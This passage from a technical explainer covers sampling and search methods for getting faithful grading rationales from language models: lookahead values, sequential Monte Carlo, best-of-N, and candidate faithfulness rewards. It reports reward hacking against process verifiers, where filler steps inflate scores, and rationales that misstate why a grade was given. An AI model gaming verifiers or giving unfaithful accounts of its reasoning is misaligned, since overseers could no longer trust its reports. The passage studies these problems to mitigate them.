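Suppose the program draws the opening from the base model and applies the reward only when choosing the ending, which it picks in proportion to base probability times potential. After a generic opening, the chance of a faithful ending is 0.1 / 0.19, or 53%. After a specific one, it is 0.9 / 0.91, or 99%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.526 + 0.2 × 0.989, or about 62%. The endings have the right probabilities given each opening, so the shortfall from 78% comes entirely from the choice of opening.

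The optimisation problem gives another way to compare these results. The following table uses rewards of 0 and −1 and β = 0.43, and adds a distribution containing only the faithful rationales.

| Distribution | Specific opening | Faithful rationale | Expected reward | Divergence from base | Objective *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 26% | −0.74 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Rewards only when due | 20% | 62% | −0.38 | 0.47 | −0.59 |
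| Target | 54% | 78% | −0.22 | 0.59 | −0.48 |
| Faithful rationales only | 69% | 100% | 0 | 1.35 | −0.59 |

The last row has the highest reward but moves farther from the base model than this value of β justifies. A designer who prefers that row should choose a smaller β.

Setting the potential of unfaithful rationales to zero does not make decoding look ahead. If a program draws the opening from the base model and then blocks unfaithful endings, all its rationales are faithful, but 80% of them have a generic opening instead of the correct 31%. Lew and colleagues correct such errors by weighting each text by the probability that remained after blocking. Here the weights are 0.1 for generic openings and 0.9 for the others, which changes their shares from 80% and 20% to 31% and 69%.

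### Prefix-only and lookahead targets

Many samplers extend several partial texts in parallel and compare them as they go. To do this, they need a distribution over partial texts at each step, called an intermediate target. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two choices. A prefix-only target uses the base probabilities and potentials up to the current token. A lookahead target multiplies these by the lookahead value, which gives each partial text exactly the probability it has under the final target.

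After the opening, the prefix-only target in the example is still 80% generic and 20% specific, because no potential has been applied yet. The lookahead target is 46% generic and 54% specific. Both lead to the same final target once the texts are complete.

A prefix-only sampler can therefore do better than 62% if it keeps enough texts and compares them across openings. For example, if 800 of 1,000 rationales from the base model have generic openings, their potentials add up to 80 + 72 = 152. The potentials of the 200 rationales with specific openings add up to 180 + 2 = 182. Choosing one of the 1,000 with probability proportional to its potential gives the correct 78%. But with only four rationales, there is a 41% chance that none has a specific opening, and later comparisons cannot correct for that.

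Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Among intermediate weights computed without knowing the continuation, the exact lookahead weight has the smallest mean squared error relative to the completed text's weight. In the two-openings example, its error is 0.073, compared with 0.599 for the prefix-only weight.

The gap overstates the practical difference because the theorem's error includes any factor common to all the weights, which a sampler removes when it normalises them. Multiplying both prefix-only weights by 0.334, their average final value, reduces the error to 0.156 without changing any decision. This is still about twice the error with exact lookahead.

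### Learning the lookahead value or estimating it by trial

Nobody can compute the exact value for real texts, so a program has to approximate it. One option is to train a separate neural network to predict the value from a partial text. Zhao and colleagues use a contrastive method, which raises the network's output on the beginnings of texts drawn, at least approximately, from the target distribution and lowers it on beginnings drawn from the distribution that the current network implies. These adjustments cancel on average when the two distributions match.

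A simpler method, included for comparison, is to have the base model finish many texts and train a classifier to predict from the beginning of each one whether the finished text will pass.

The accuracy of a learned value depends heavily on the task. Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence between the target and a sampler that used their learned values to choose each token (zero is a perfect match). The divergence was 0.47 for one-star product reviews and 8.87 for filling in 15 tokens before a fixed 10-token ending. Fewer beginnings lead naturally to one exact ending than to a bad review. A reward that depends on precise details of a student's answer may be closer to the harder case, though nobody has tested that here.

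Hwang and colleagues train a value network for agents built on commercial models whose weights and probabilities they cannot access. To simplify training, the network predicts the average future reward instead of the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, which the exact formula requires. The two quantities differ whenever the outcome is uncertain. In the grading example, the simplification would change the lookahead values from 0.19 and 0.91 to 0.13 and 0.79. A program that sampled the opening using the simplified values would choose the specific one 61% of the time instead of 54%. In their experiments, the simpler version performed well compared with the exact one, which is harder to train and takes more computation.

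The alternative is to estimate the value during generation. The program has the base model finish the partial text several times, multiplies the future potentials in each trial, and averages the results. This needs no training, and the estimate is correct on average but noisy. With two trials, the estimate for the generic opening, whose true value is 0.19, is 0.1 in 81% of cases, 0.55 in 18% and 1 in 1%. Even so, the mean squared error of the resulting weight is only 0.109, much closer to the error with exact lookahead than to the error with no lookahead.

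Trial continuations take a lot of compute because the program has to generate them every time it runs. Two full trials for each of ten candidate tokens, at every step of a 300-token rationale, would require generating roughly 900,000 tokens. A learned value takes much less compute per use, but it depends on both the base model and the potentials, so changing either requires new training.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues save computation by using lookahead selectively. Their sampler extends texts in blocks of 64 or 512 tokens under a prefix-only target. It looks ahead only to decide whether to replace the latest block of a low-scoring duplicate, running two trials for each text it assesses. The extension stage sharpens each token's base probabilities separately, whereas the replacement stage raises the base probability of the whole text to a power. The proofs cover each stage's target separately,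 so they do not guarantee that the combined procedure samples from either target.

An error in the lookahead value matters less if the sampler corrects for it. Zhao and colleagues keep the true potential at the final step and weight each text to correct for the difference between its probability under the target and the probability with which the program drew it. Poor lookahead values then waste computation, but the samples still approach the target distribution as the number of parallel texts grows. Without this correction, a program that inserts a wrong value into the next-token rule samples from a different distribution.

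### When the first token is the grade

Looking ahead can change an answer-first grader's grade, just as choosing among finished texts can. Suppose the first token is a grade instead of an opening phrase, with probability 0.8 for 1 point and 0.2 for 2 points, and the chances of a faithful rationale afterwards are the same as before. The target distribution then gives 2 points a probability of 0.54, more than double the original, because the model is more likely to write a faithful rationale for that grade.

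A designer who wants to leave the grades alone has to say so in the target. With *a* for the grade and *r* now for the rationale, as in the previous section, a suitable form is

$$\pi(a, r \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\,\frac{p(r \mid x, a)\,\varphi(r)}{L(a)}$$

where *L*(*a*) is the lookahead value after the grade. Dividing by it renormalises the rationales separately for each grade. The grades keep their probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the chance of a faithful rationale is 62%. That is the same figure that resulted from applying rewards too late to the opening phrase, but here it is the correct answer to a different problem.

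### What the guarantee covers

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between two failures, choosing a target that does not capture the goal and sampling badly from the target. All the results about lookahead values and convergence concern sampling. Under their assumptions, they guarantee that a program draws texts from the stated target, but not that the reward in that target measures faithfulness.

The example so far assumed a scorer that recognises faithful rationales. A different scorer might give a potential of 1 to any rationale with a specific opening and 0.1 to any other. In biology, where specific openings usually lead to faithful rationales, perfect sampling with this scorer still raises the faithful share from 26% to 67%. Suppose the school then uses it for chemistry, where the model's specific openings contain impressive terms not drawn from the student's answer. Only 5% of rationales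 with these openings are faithful, while the figure for generic openings is 10%, as in biology. Perfect sampling would then lower the faithful share from the base model's 9% to about 6%.

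## Choosing the rewards

No available reward measures faithfulness directly, so it helps to try each one on a case where the cause of the answer is known.

The biology grader that took off a point for "disolves" is a test case for faithfulness rewards. Such a reward should favour the rationale that attributes the lost point to the spelling over the more convincing one that attributes it to the account of exocytosis. As before, *x* is the input, *r* the rationale and *a* the answer. *R* is the reward, which is converted to a potential by exp(*R*/β).

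### A classifier's verdict on the answer

The simplest reward ignores the rationale. A classifier, usually a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, reads the input and gives each possible answer a probability *c*(*a* | *x*). The reward is

$$R = \log c(a \mid x)$$

With β = 1, the potential equals the classifier's probability. If the base model gives 1 point a probability of 0.8 and 2 points 0.2, and the classifier gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.08 and 0.18. After normalizing, 2 points has a probability of 69% under the target distribution. Li and colleagues use a stricter version in Drift, which allows only the label the classifier rates most probable.

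This reward measures agreement with the classifier, which is useful if the classifier is accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the quality of the rationale. In an answer-first grader, all rationales for the same grade earn the same reward, so the reward cannot rank the two rationales in the test case. It can also make a faithful rationale harder to write. If the classifier changes a grade from 1 to 2, the base model has to explain a grade that the classifier caused, without any information about the classifier's reasons.

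### The likelihood under an expert model

An expert model trained on marked biology answers can score the rationale's text. If *q* is the expert's distribution and the rationale has *T* tokens, the average log-likelihood is

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(r_t \mid x, a, r_{<t})$$

Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens can change which text scores higher. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log-likelihood of −6.9, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have −10.2. The shorter text has the higher total, although the longer one has the higher average (−0.51 against −0.69).

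The score measures how closely a rationale resembles what the expert would write about the same input. That can help against vagueness, because an expert trained on specific comments will assign a lower probability to "shows some understanding" than to a mention of exocytosis. Drift relies on this effect for its rationale reward. But the expert's probabilities reflect what the expert's grade is based on, and the base model's grade may have been based on something else. In the test case, only the exocytosis rationale reads like an examiner's comment, so this reward would probably choose it wrongly over the spelling rationale.

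### Step-by-step verifiers

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score an output as a whole, from process reward models, which score the intermediate steps. A process reward model takes the question and all the steps so far, and returns a score for the latest step. Training one usually requires a correctness label for each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that solutions in two common benchmarks average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labelling every step is several times more work than marking final answers.

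The designer also has to combine the step scores into one reward. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the last score for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success, and the lowest score for a model that looks for the first error. The choice affects which texts win. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the program then adds three filler steps that score 0.99 each:

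| Rule | Three steps | With filler added |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average score | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The survey describes models that raise their process rewards by adding wordy but empty steps. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public verifiers on 4,687 chains of reasoning, altering them in ways that left the correctness labels unchanged. Two verifiers were most sensitive to a step's position in the chain, and two others to inflated step counts.

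Even when wording doesn't affect these verifiers' scores, they can miss broken logic. Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions. One verifier's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but another's mostly stayed the same. They also trained a small language model to maximise verifier scores on competition problems. The model scored above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of them. A model that small would have struggled with those problems anyway, but the verifier should not have given its failed attempts high scores.

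Even a perfect verifier would measure only whether a rationale is correct, not whether it gives the grader's real reason for the score. It should penalise a rationale that deducts a point for a misspelling, because that step is wrong under the marking scheme, even if the misspelling was why the grader deducted the point. Conversely, a grader could award 2 points because the answer was long and then correctly describe both processes in its rationale, and every step would pass the verifier.

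### The correct answer as evidence

A reward can use a known correct answer without anyone labelling the steps. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, gave an early explicit statement of the idea, building on a 2022 training method called the self-taught reasoner. They treat the rationale as a hidden, or latent, variable. The probability of the correct answer *a*\* is an average over all rationales, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each rationale once the answer is known:

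$$p(a^* \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a^* \mid x, r), \qquad p(r \mid x, a^*) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\,p(a^* \mid x, r)}{p(a^* \mid x)}$$

The second formula is a target distribution with potential $p(a^* \mid x, r)$. In the main version, the rationale ends by stating the answer, so the potential is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The program keeps one rationale for each training question, generates a new one, and replaces the old one if the new one reaches the correct answer. It then trains the model on the kept rationales. This improved accuracy on school mathematics more than the self-taught reasoner did. However, a rationale that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning gets the same potential as a sound one.

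Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, divide the credit among the tokens. They call their framework CoT-Flow and describe it as probabilistic flow reasoning. The score for a token is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer when that token joins the rationale:

$$v_t = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid x, r_{\le t})}{p(a^* \mid x, r_{<t})} = \log\frac{p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}, a^*)}{p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}$$

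The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. The first measures what the token does for the answer. The second compares how likely the token is when the answer is known with how likely it is when the answer is unknown. Adding the scores cancels all the intermediate terms:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = \log p(a^* \mid x, r) - \log p(a^* \mid x)$$

Suppose the grader assigns a probability of 0.40 to a grade of 2 points before any rationale, 0.50 after a sentence crediting endocytosis, and 0.95 after one crediting exocytosis. The sentences score log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22 and log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64, for a total of 0.87 after rounding. But the sentence "The grade is 2 points", which gives no reason for the grade, might raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.99 and score 0.91, more than the real explanation.

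The score also depends on how uncertain the model was at the start. If a grade of 2 points already had a probability of 0.98, even a faithful rationale could score no more than 0.02. In a grader that gives its answer first, the score would only describe how the rationale could have changed a grade that the model had already given.

During decoding the correct answer is unknown, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a prompt. They run the model once on the ordinary question and once on the question with a note claiming that the model has been given the correct answer, although the note contains no answer. At each step the program considers only tokens that are reasonably probable in the ordinary run and picks the one whose log-probability rises most in the second run. This "latent label" often worked about as well as the real answer, but without an answer in the prompt, the rise in log-probability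 no longer measures progress towards a particular answer.

CoT-Flow's rule also differs from exact sampling. The probability $p(a^* \mid x, r_{\le t})$ is the lookahead value when the potential is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. Exact sampling would therefore multiply each token's base probability by exp($v_t$). CoT-Flow uses the base probability only to exclude unlikely tokens, then picks the remaining token with the largest $v_t$.

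Liu and colleagues compared this rule with one that picks the most probable token under the second prompt. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 40.8% with ordinary decoding, 46.2% with the second prompt alone and 56.7% with CoT-Flow. On the 2025 competition, it scored 33.1% with the second prompt alone and 30.8% with CoT-Flow. The gain also depended on the length limit. Averaged over the 2024 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, CoT-Flow led 48.4% to 42.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but trailed 67.9% to 68.8% with about 32,000. Part of its advantage may therefore come from finishing sooner. The experiments measured accuracy and length, not whether the shorter rationales were more faithful.

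### Inferring which steps are true

CoT-Flow asks which text makes the correct answer likelier. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, keep the text fixed and ask which of its statements are true. They give each of the *N* statements a hidden label, true or false, and write the labels as a list *v*. The reward for a list is the joint probability of those labels and the correct answer:

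$$R(v) = p(v, a^* \mid x, r) = p(v \mid x, r)\,p(a^* \mid x, r, v)$$

This reward is non-negative, so it can serve directly as a potential. For example, a rationale might contain the two statements "The student describes endocytosis" and "The student does not describe exocytosis". The second is false, and the correct grade is 2. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| First statement | Second statement | Probability of labels | Probability of 2 points given labels | Joint probability | Share of total |
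|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 18% |
| True | False | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 64% |
| False | True | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4% |
| False | False | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 14% |

The rationale looks entirely true from its wording alone. The second row becomes the most likely once we account for the correct grade.

With twenty statements there are over a million lists, so the program searches instead of scoring them all. The method, Veracity Search, works as follows:

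1. Go through the statements in order and give each the label that makes the correct answer and the labels so far more probable.
2. Pick a statement at random and propose reversing its label.
3. Accept the change if it raises the reward. Otherwise accept it with probability $(R_{\text{new}}/R_{\text{old}})^{b}$, where *b* is a positive number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually raising *b* so that harmful changes become rarer.

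In the example, the program always accepts a move from the first row to the second. With *b* = 1, it accepts the reverse move 28% of the time. Sometimes accepting a worse list helps it escape from one that no single change can improve.

Kim and colleagues planted errors in chains of reasoning and measured the share of statements that each method labelled correctly. With Qwen3-8B, Veracity Search scored 94.5% on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, compared with 69.2% for the best prompting method. On everyday-knowledge questions, the scores were 93.1% and 59.0%. The gain was much smaller in school mathematics, at 75.1% against 69.5%, partly because a program that marks a calculation as false must still redo it before checking the steps that follow.

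The prompting methods also received the correct answer, so access to it does not explain the difference. They prompted the model for labels after giving it the answer, whereas Veracity Search scored each set of labels by how well it predicted the answer. Here too, the order of the labels and the answer can change the model's probabilities.

Scoring a new rationale requires a version of the reward that works without the correct answer. Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict the labels from the search using only the question and rationale. After training on logic problems with four deductions, Qwen3-8B labelled about 95.5% of statements correctly in problems with five. However, most of the evidence comes from planted errors, and models may make other kinds of mistakes.

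A decoder could reward rationales for the share of their statements that this model labels true. The spelling rationale would again score poorly. Its statement "The misspelling costs a point" accurately describes the grader, but it would be labeled false because the labels concern the subject matter and the marking scheme does not deduct points for spelling. Deleting the statement or inserting "not" would make the rationale more accurate about the biology but hide the cause of the grade.

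### Whether the steps support the answer

*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents FAME, an older system that already had a score with "faithful" in its name. FAME answers multiple-choice science questions by constructing an explicit proof for each option. Each proof is a tree whose leaves are facts from a fixed collection and whose higher nodes are conclusions drawn from the nodes below them.

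For an option *H* and a tree *S* of |*S*| steps, the reward has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Valid}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} V(s), \qquad \mathrm{Faithful}(S, H) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(h, H) + V(h \to H)}{2}$$

*V* is a trained verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how likely a conclusion is to follow from its premises. The highest conclusion in the tree is *h*, and sim measures how similar its wording and meaning are to the option's. The total reward is the average of the two parts. If two steps score 0.9 and 0.7, the similarity is 0.6, and the last inference scores 0.8, then the parts are 0.8 and 0.7 and the reward is 0.75.

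FAME uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose whether to retrieve a fact, draw a conclusion or stop. The search tries out possible actions and passes the resulting rewards back to the choices that led to them. FAME answered 67.1% of questions correctly on the main benchmark, compared with 53.1% for the best earlier system. On the development questions, accuracy was 67.7% with both parts of the reward, 61.0% without the validity part and 52.9% without the faithfulness part.

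Human judges then examined the reasoning for 50 questions. They accepted every fact, every step and the conclusion in 46% of FAME's proofs, compared with 14% of those from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had answered 92% of the questions correctly, so most of its correct answers came with proofs that the judges did not fully accept.

Hong and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the answer follows from the written steps. This is partly true of FAME by design, because the system picks its answer by comparing the scores of the trees, though it also counts the judgement of a separate language model that reads both the option and the tree. An ordinary grader has no such link between its rationale and its grade. A rationale stating that endocytosis earns one point and exocytosis earns none fully supports a grade of 1, so it would score well on the second part of the reward even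 if the misspelling had decided the grade.

### Whether the rationale predicts behaviour

A reward that compares the rationale with what the model does on a changed input comes much closer to faithfulness. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, formulate one for chains of thought. The program finds the factor that the rationale calls decisive, changes that factor in the input, and runs the model again. Let *a*′ be the answer to the changed input *x*′. Then

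$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r \text{ explains the behaviour on both } x \text{ and } x' \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the spelling rationale, the program corrects "disolves", the grade rises to 2, and the reward is 0. For the exocytosis rationale, it adds the supposedly missing explanation and leaves the misspelling alone. The grade stays at 1 and the reward is −1. Of the rewards considered here, only this one ranks the two rationales correctly because of what caused the grade.

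Researchers had already used such comparisons to evaluate rationales, and Pres and colleagues propose using them as a reward in training. They offer no new experiment on this reward, but they warn that a model may satisfy a consistency test with overcautious, unhelpful text. The rationale "The grade reflects the student's answer as a whole" would pass if replacing the answer with a blank page changed the grade. A partial explanation can also pass. If removing the exocytosis passage lowers the grade from 1 to 0, the rationale "1 point for describing exocytosis" is consistent with that test but omits the point lost to spelling.

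In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with a related reward. A second language model, the simulator, reads the original question, the rationale and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. The rationale gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right. Because a simulator choosing between two options will often be right by luck, Hase and Potts also run one that does not read the rationale. A rationale counts as helpful if only the simulator that read it is right, and as harmful if only the other one is. Vague rationales should gain little here, because they don't help the simulator predict a particular answer.

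Some of the changed questions removed a planted cue, such as a supposed professor's opinion. A good rationale had to indicate that the cue influenced the answer if, and only if, removing it changed the answer. Hase and Potts therefore used the square root of the product of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator correctly identified, and the same share for uninfluenced answers. A style of rationale that nearly always attributed the answer to the cue might have rates of 0.9 and 0.4, for a score of only 0.6.

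Training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points on more general changes to the questions, such as asking about a different object. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for it. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence much better than it learned to explain its answers in general.

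Decoding could use the same reward without training the base model, and figures from Hase and Potts suggest how much this might help. For the general changes, a single rationale typically let the simulator predict correctly about 75% of the time. When the model wrote eight, at least one succeeded in about 85% of cases, so choosing among them would not have helped in the remaining 15%.

If the designer fixes the changed inputs in advance, the program can save computation by grading them once and reusing the results for every candidate rationale. If the change instead depends on the rationale, as Pres and colleagues propose, each candidate may need a new run of the model. In either case, a simulator or another judge has to read the result.

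### Timing and combination

A sampler can compare partial texts only by rewards it can already compute. The table gives the earliest useful point for each reward.

| Reward | What it needs | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's verdict | Classifier trained on labelled answers | When the answer appears | Everything in the rationale |
| Expert likelihood | Expert model and its token probabilities | Each token | The base model's own reasons |
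| Step verifier | Process reward model | Each step | Wrong reasons that caused the answer |
| Gain in answer probability | Known answer, or a prompt in its place | Each token | Whether the text justifies the answer |
| Inferred truth of steps | Known answer, or a model trained on the search results | End | Whether the true steps had any influence |
| Support for the answer | Verifier for single inferences | Each step | Whether the model relied on those steps |
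| Behaviour on changed inputs | Extra runs of the model and a judge | End | Causes that none of the changes test |

The reward closest to faithfulness is available last, so guiding generation earlier requires estimating a lookahead value or adding a second reward. Adding rewards multiplies their potentials, and the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the expert's average log-likelihood is −1 for the exocytosis rationale and −3 for the spelling rationale, while their rewards for behaviour on changed inputs are −1 and 0. With equal weights the totals are −2 and −3, so the false exocytosis rationale scores higher. The spelling rationale scores higher only if the weight on behaviour is more than twice the weight on the expert's log-likelihood.

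## Choosing a sampling or search algorithm

A target distribution specifies how often each rationale should appear, but a program can generate only a few of the possible rationales. The algorithm determines which ones the program generates, when it scores them and which one it returns. Some algorithms aim to draw a sample from the target distribution, while others search for the single rationale with the highest reward.

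### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-N is the simplest algorithm. It samples *N* complete texts independently from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward.

Importance sampling can start from the same *N* texts, but it chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to their potentials. The program may also draw the texts from some other distribution *q*, called the proposal. Each text's weight then corrects for the mismatch:

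$$w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\varphi(y)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Zhao and colleagues point out that every weight equals *Z* if the proposal is the target. A poor proposal produces a few large weights and many negligible ones, so most of the texts contribute almost nothing.

The grader example with the two openings shows how the algorithms differ. In this example, the base model writes a faithful rationale 26% of the time, and the rate under the target with β = 0.43 is 78%. The table below gives each algorithm's chance of returning a faithful rationale.

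| Texts written | Best-of-N | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 70% | 58% |
| 16 | 99% | 74% |
| No limit | 100% | 78% |

Importance sampling approaches the target and stays there, whereas best-of-N reaches 78% with five texts and then overshoots. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) explains that best-of-N has no fixed target because raising *N* acts like lowering β. The paper derives an approximate β for each *N* under strong assumptions about how rewards are distributed. With only two possible rewards, as here, each *N* matches a β exactly, and the β for 16 texts is about 0.17.

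### A typical report or the best-looking one

Best-of-N looks better in that table only because the reward identifies faithful rationales perfectly. Suppose instead that the reward favours rationales that sound like an examiner's. The grader has deducted a point for the misspelling "disolves", and 95% of its base model's rationales cite the spelling, while 5% cite the account of exocytosis. The reward gives the false exocytosis rationale 1 and the spelling rationale 0. With β = 1, the target distribution gives the false rationale a probability of 12.5%, but best-of-16 returns it 56% of the time and best-of-64 returns it 96%.

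A sample from the target distribution still reflects what the model usually writes about its grade, while the highest-scoring text may be a rare one that happens to earn a high reward. This is a reason to prefer sampling when the rationale is meant as a typical report, but it helps only if the base model's usual account is true. If 95% of the model's rationales falsely attributed the grade to exocytosis, the target would give that account a probability of 98%.

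Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about reasoning in general in *Rollout Roulette*. They argue that a reward model's errors affect the peak of the target distribution more than its typical set, the region that contains most of the probability. Their evidence is mainly empirical and comes from accuracy on mathematics problems.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-tuned *N* achieves the optimal win rate under minimal conditions on the two models. Win rate is how often a judge prefers one text to another. It suits a service whose users pick the answer they like, but a teacher's preference between rationales reflects plausibility, so a high win rate is weak evidence of faithfulness.

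A program that has drawn several samples can also return the most representative one. Faria and Smith choose the text with the highest average similarity to the others, measured by shared words. When each text ends in a definite answer, such as a number, they count only matching answers as similar, which makes the rule a majority vote. If the spelling was the stated cause in 14 of 16 sampled rationales, this rule would very probably return one of those 14.

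### Searching through unfinished texts

Best-of-N and importance sampling finish every text, including those that start badly, while reward-scored beam search drops bad starts early. For example, it might keep four partial texts, extend each in four ways, score all 16 results and keep the best four. Ordinary beam search does the same but scores with the model's probabilities instead of the reward.

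The selection treats small reward differences as exact. Suppose a reward model scores generic openings at 0.51 and specific ones at 0.49. If at least four of the 16 candidates are generic, the program discards every specific opening and cannot recover any of them. A variant called DVTS runs several independent searches in parallel, so one early mistake cannot affect them all.

Monte Carlo tree search, which FAME used to build its proofs, can return to an opening it has neglected. The program builds a tree of partial texts and repeats four steps:

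1. Starting from the beginning of the text, follow the branch with the highest selection score at each fork.
2. Add a new continuation at the end of that path.
3. Finish the text and compute its reward.
4. Update the average reward and the number of visits for every branch on the path.

A common selection score for a branch is

$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the branch's average reward, *n* is its number of visits, $n_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the fork, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose the generic opening has averaged 0.3 over six visits and the specific opening 0.2 over two. With *c* = 1, their scores are 0.89 and 1.22, so the program tries the specific opening next.

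Beam search and tree search both search for a high-scoring text, so neither returns a sample from the target distribution. Tree search also needs many simulations before its averages are reliable. Its branches usually have to be sentences or reasoning steps, because a branch for every token in the vocabulary would make the tree too wide.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also drops bad starts early, but it aims for a sample. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s as particle filtering, and Lew and colleagues introduced it as a way to steer language models in 2023. The program maintains *N* partial texts, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. It then repeats three steps until every text is complete:

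1. **Propose.** Extend each particle by drawing a token, or a block of tokens, from the proposal *q*.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each particle's weight by an incremental weight.
3. **Resample.** If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop most of the light ones.

Let $\gamma_t$ be the intermediate target for partial texts at step *t*, before normalisation. The incremental weight is

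$$w_t = \frac{\gamma_t(y_{1:t})}{\gamma_{t-1}(y_{<t})\,q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

For a prefix-only target, this becomes

$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$$

A lookahead target multiplies this by $L_t(y_{1:t}) / L_{t-1}(y_{<t})$, the change in the lookahead value.

If the base model is the proposal, the fraction *p*/*q* equals 1 and the prefix-only weight is the potential. A better proposal wastes fewer particles. For example, a designer could prompt the grader to be specific, which might raise the share of specific openings from 20% to 50%. The fraction would then be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for each specific opening and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each generic one. The program would explore specific openings more often without changing the target.

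Lew and colleagues suggest prompted proposals of this kind. They also tested how much a good proposal helps on a task that required sentences likely under two prompts at once. Sampling each token using both prompts gave better samples than sampling from one prompt and using the other only for weighting, although both methods had the same target distribution.

Only some rewards can go into the proposal. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) distinguishes efficient potentials, which the program can evaluate for every possible next token, from expensive ones, which it applies only to the tokens it has drawn. An expert model that shares the base model's vocabulary could help choose each token, since one pass gives probabilities for every possible next token, but a test on changed inputs can contribute only to the final weight.

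The usual measure of how evenly the particles share the weight is the effective sample size. Divide the weights by their sum to get normalised weights $\tilde W_1, \dots, \tilde W_N$. Then

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde W_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of particles, *N*, when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Many programs resample when it falls below *N*/2, which is 2 for four particles.

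| Normalised weights | Sum of squares | Effective sample size | Resample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 | 2.4 | No |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.73 | 1.4 | Yes |

With weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, all four particles continue and keep their weights. With weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the program draws four new particles from the old ones, using the weights as probabilities. On average, the heavy particle gets 3.4 copies and each of the others gets 0.2. The copies then get equal weights. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* sets each weight to the average of the old weights, which preserves the total weight and therefore the program's running estimate of *Z*.

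Once the texts are complete, the program returns one of them with probability proportional to its weight. The result approaches a sample from the target as *N* grows. If the program never resamples, the procedure reduces to importance sampling. If it returns the text with the highest reward, the result is no longer a sample from the target, even if the program carried out the earlier steps correctly.

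### How resampling loses diversity

When one particle has a weight of 0.85, there is a 52% chance that all four new particles are copies of it. The copies can continue differently, but they share every word written so far, so if that opening is wrong, no particle has a better one. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) observes that this kind of resampling fills the pool with repeats exactly where the weights have collapsed.

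Reward models make this worse when they are too confident about early steps. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a process reward model's scores for partial solutions were consistently too high compared with how often those solutions turned out to be correct. Runs with a larger effective sample size also tended to solve more problems, although this correlation alone does not show that diversity caused the success.

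Better resampling can reduce the loss. Systematic resampling places evenly spaced points along the cumulative weights, starting from one random offset. In the four-particle example, it gives the heavy particle three or four copies, and the chance of four falls from 52% to 40%. Lew and colleagues extend several copies of each particle, then select among the results. They always keep the heaviest ones, choose randomly among the rest without picking any twice, and adjust the weights to keep the estimates unbiased.

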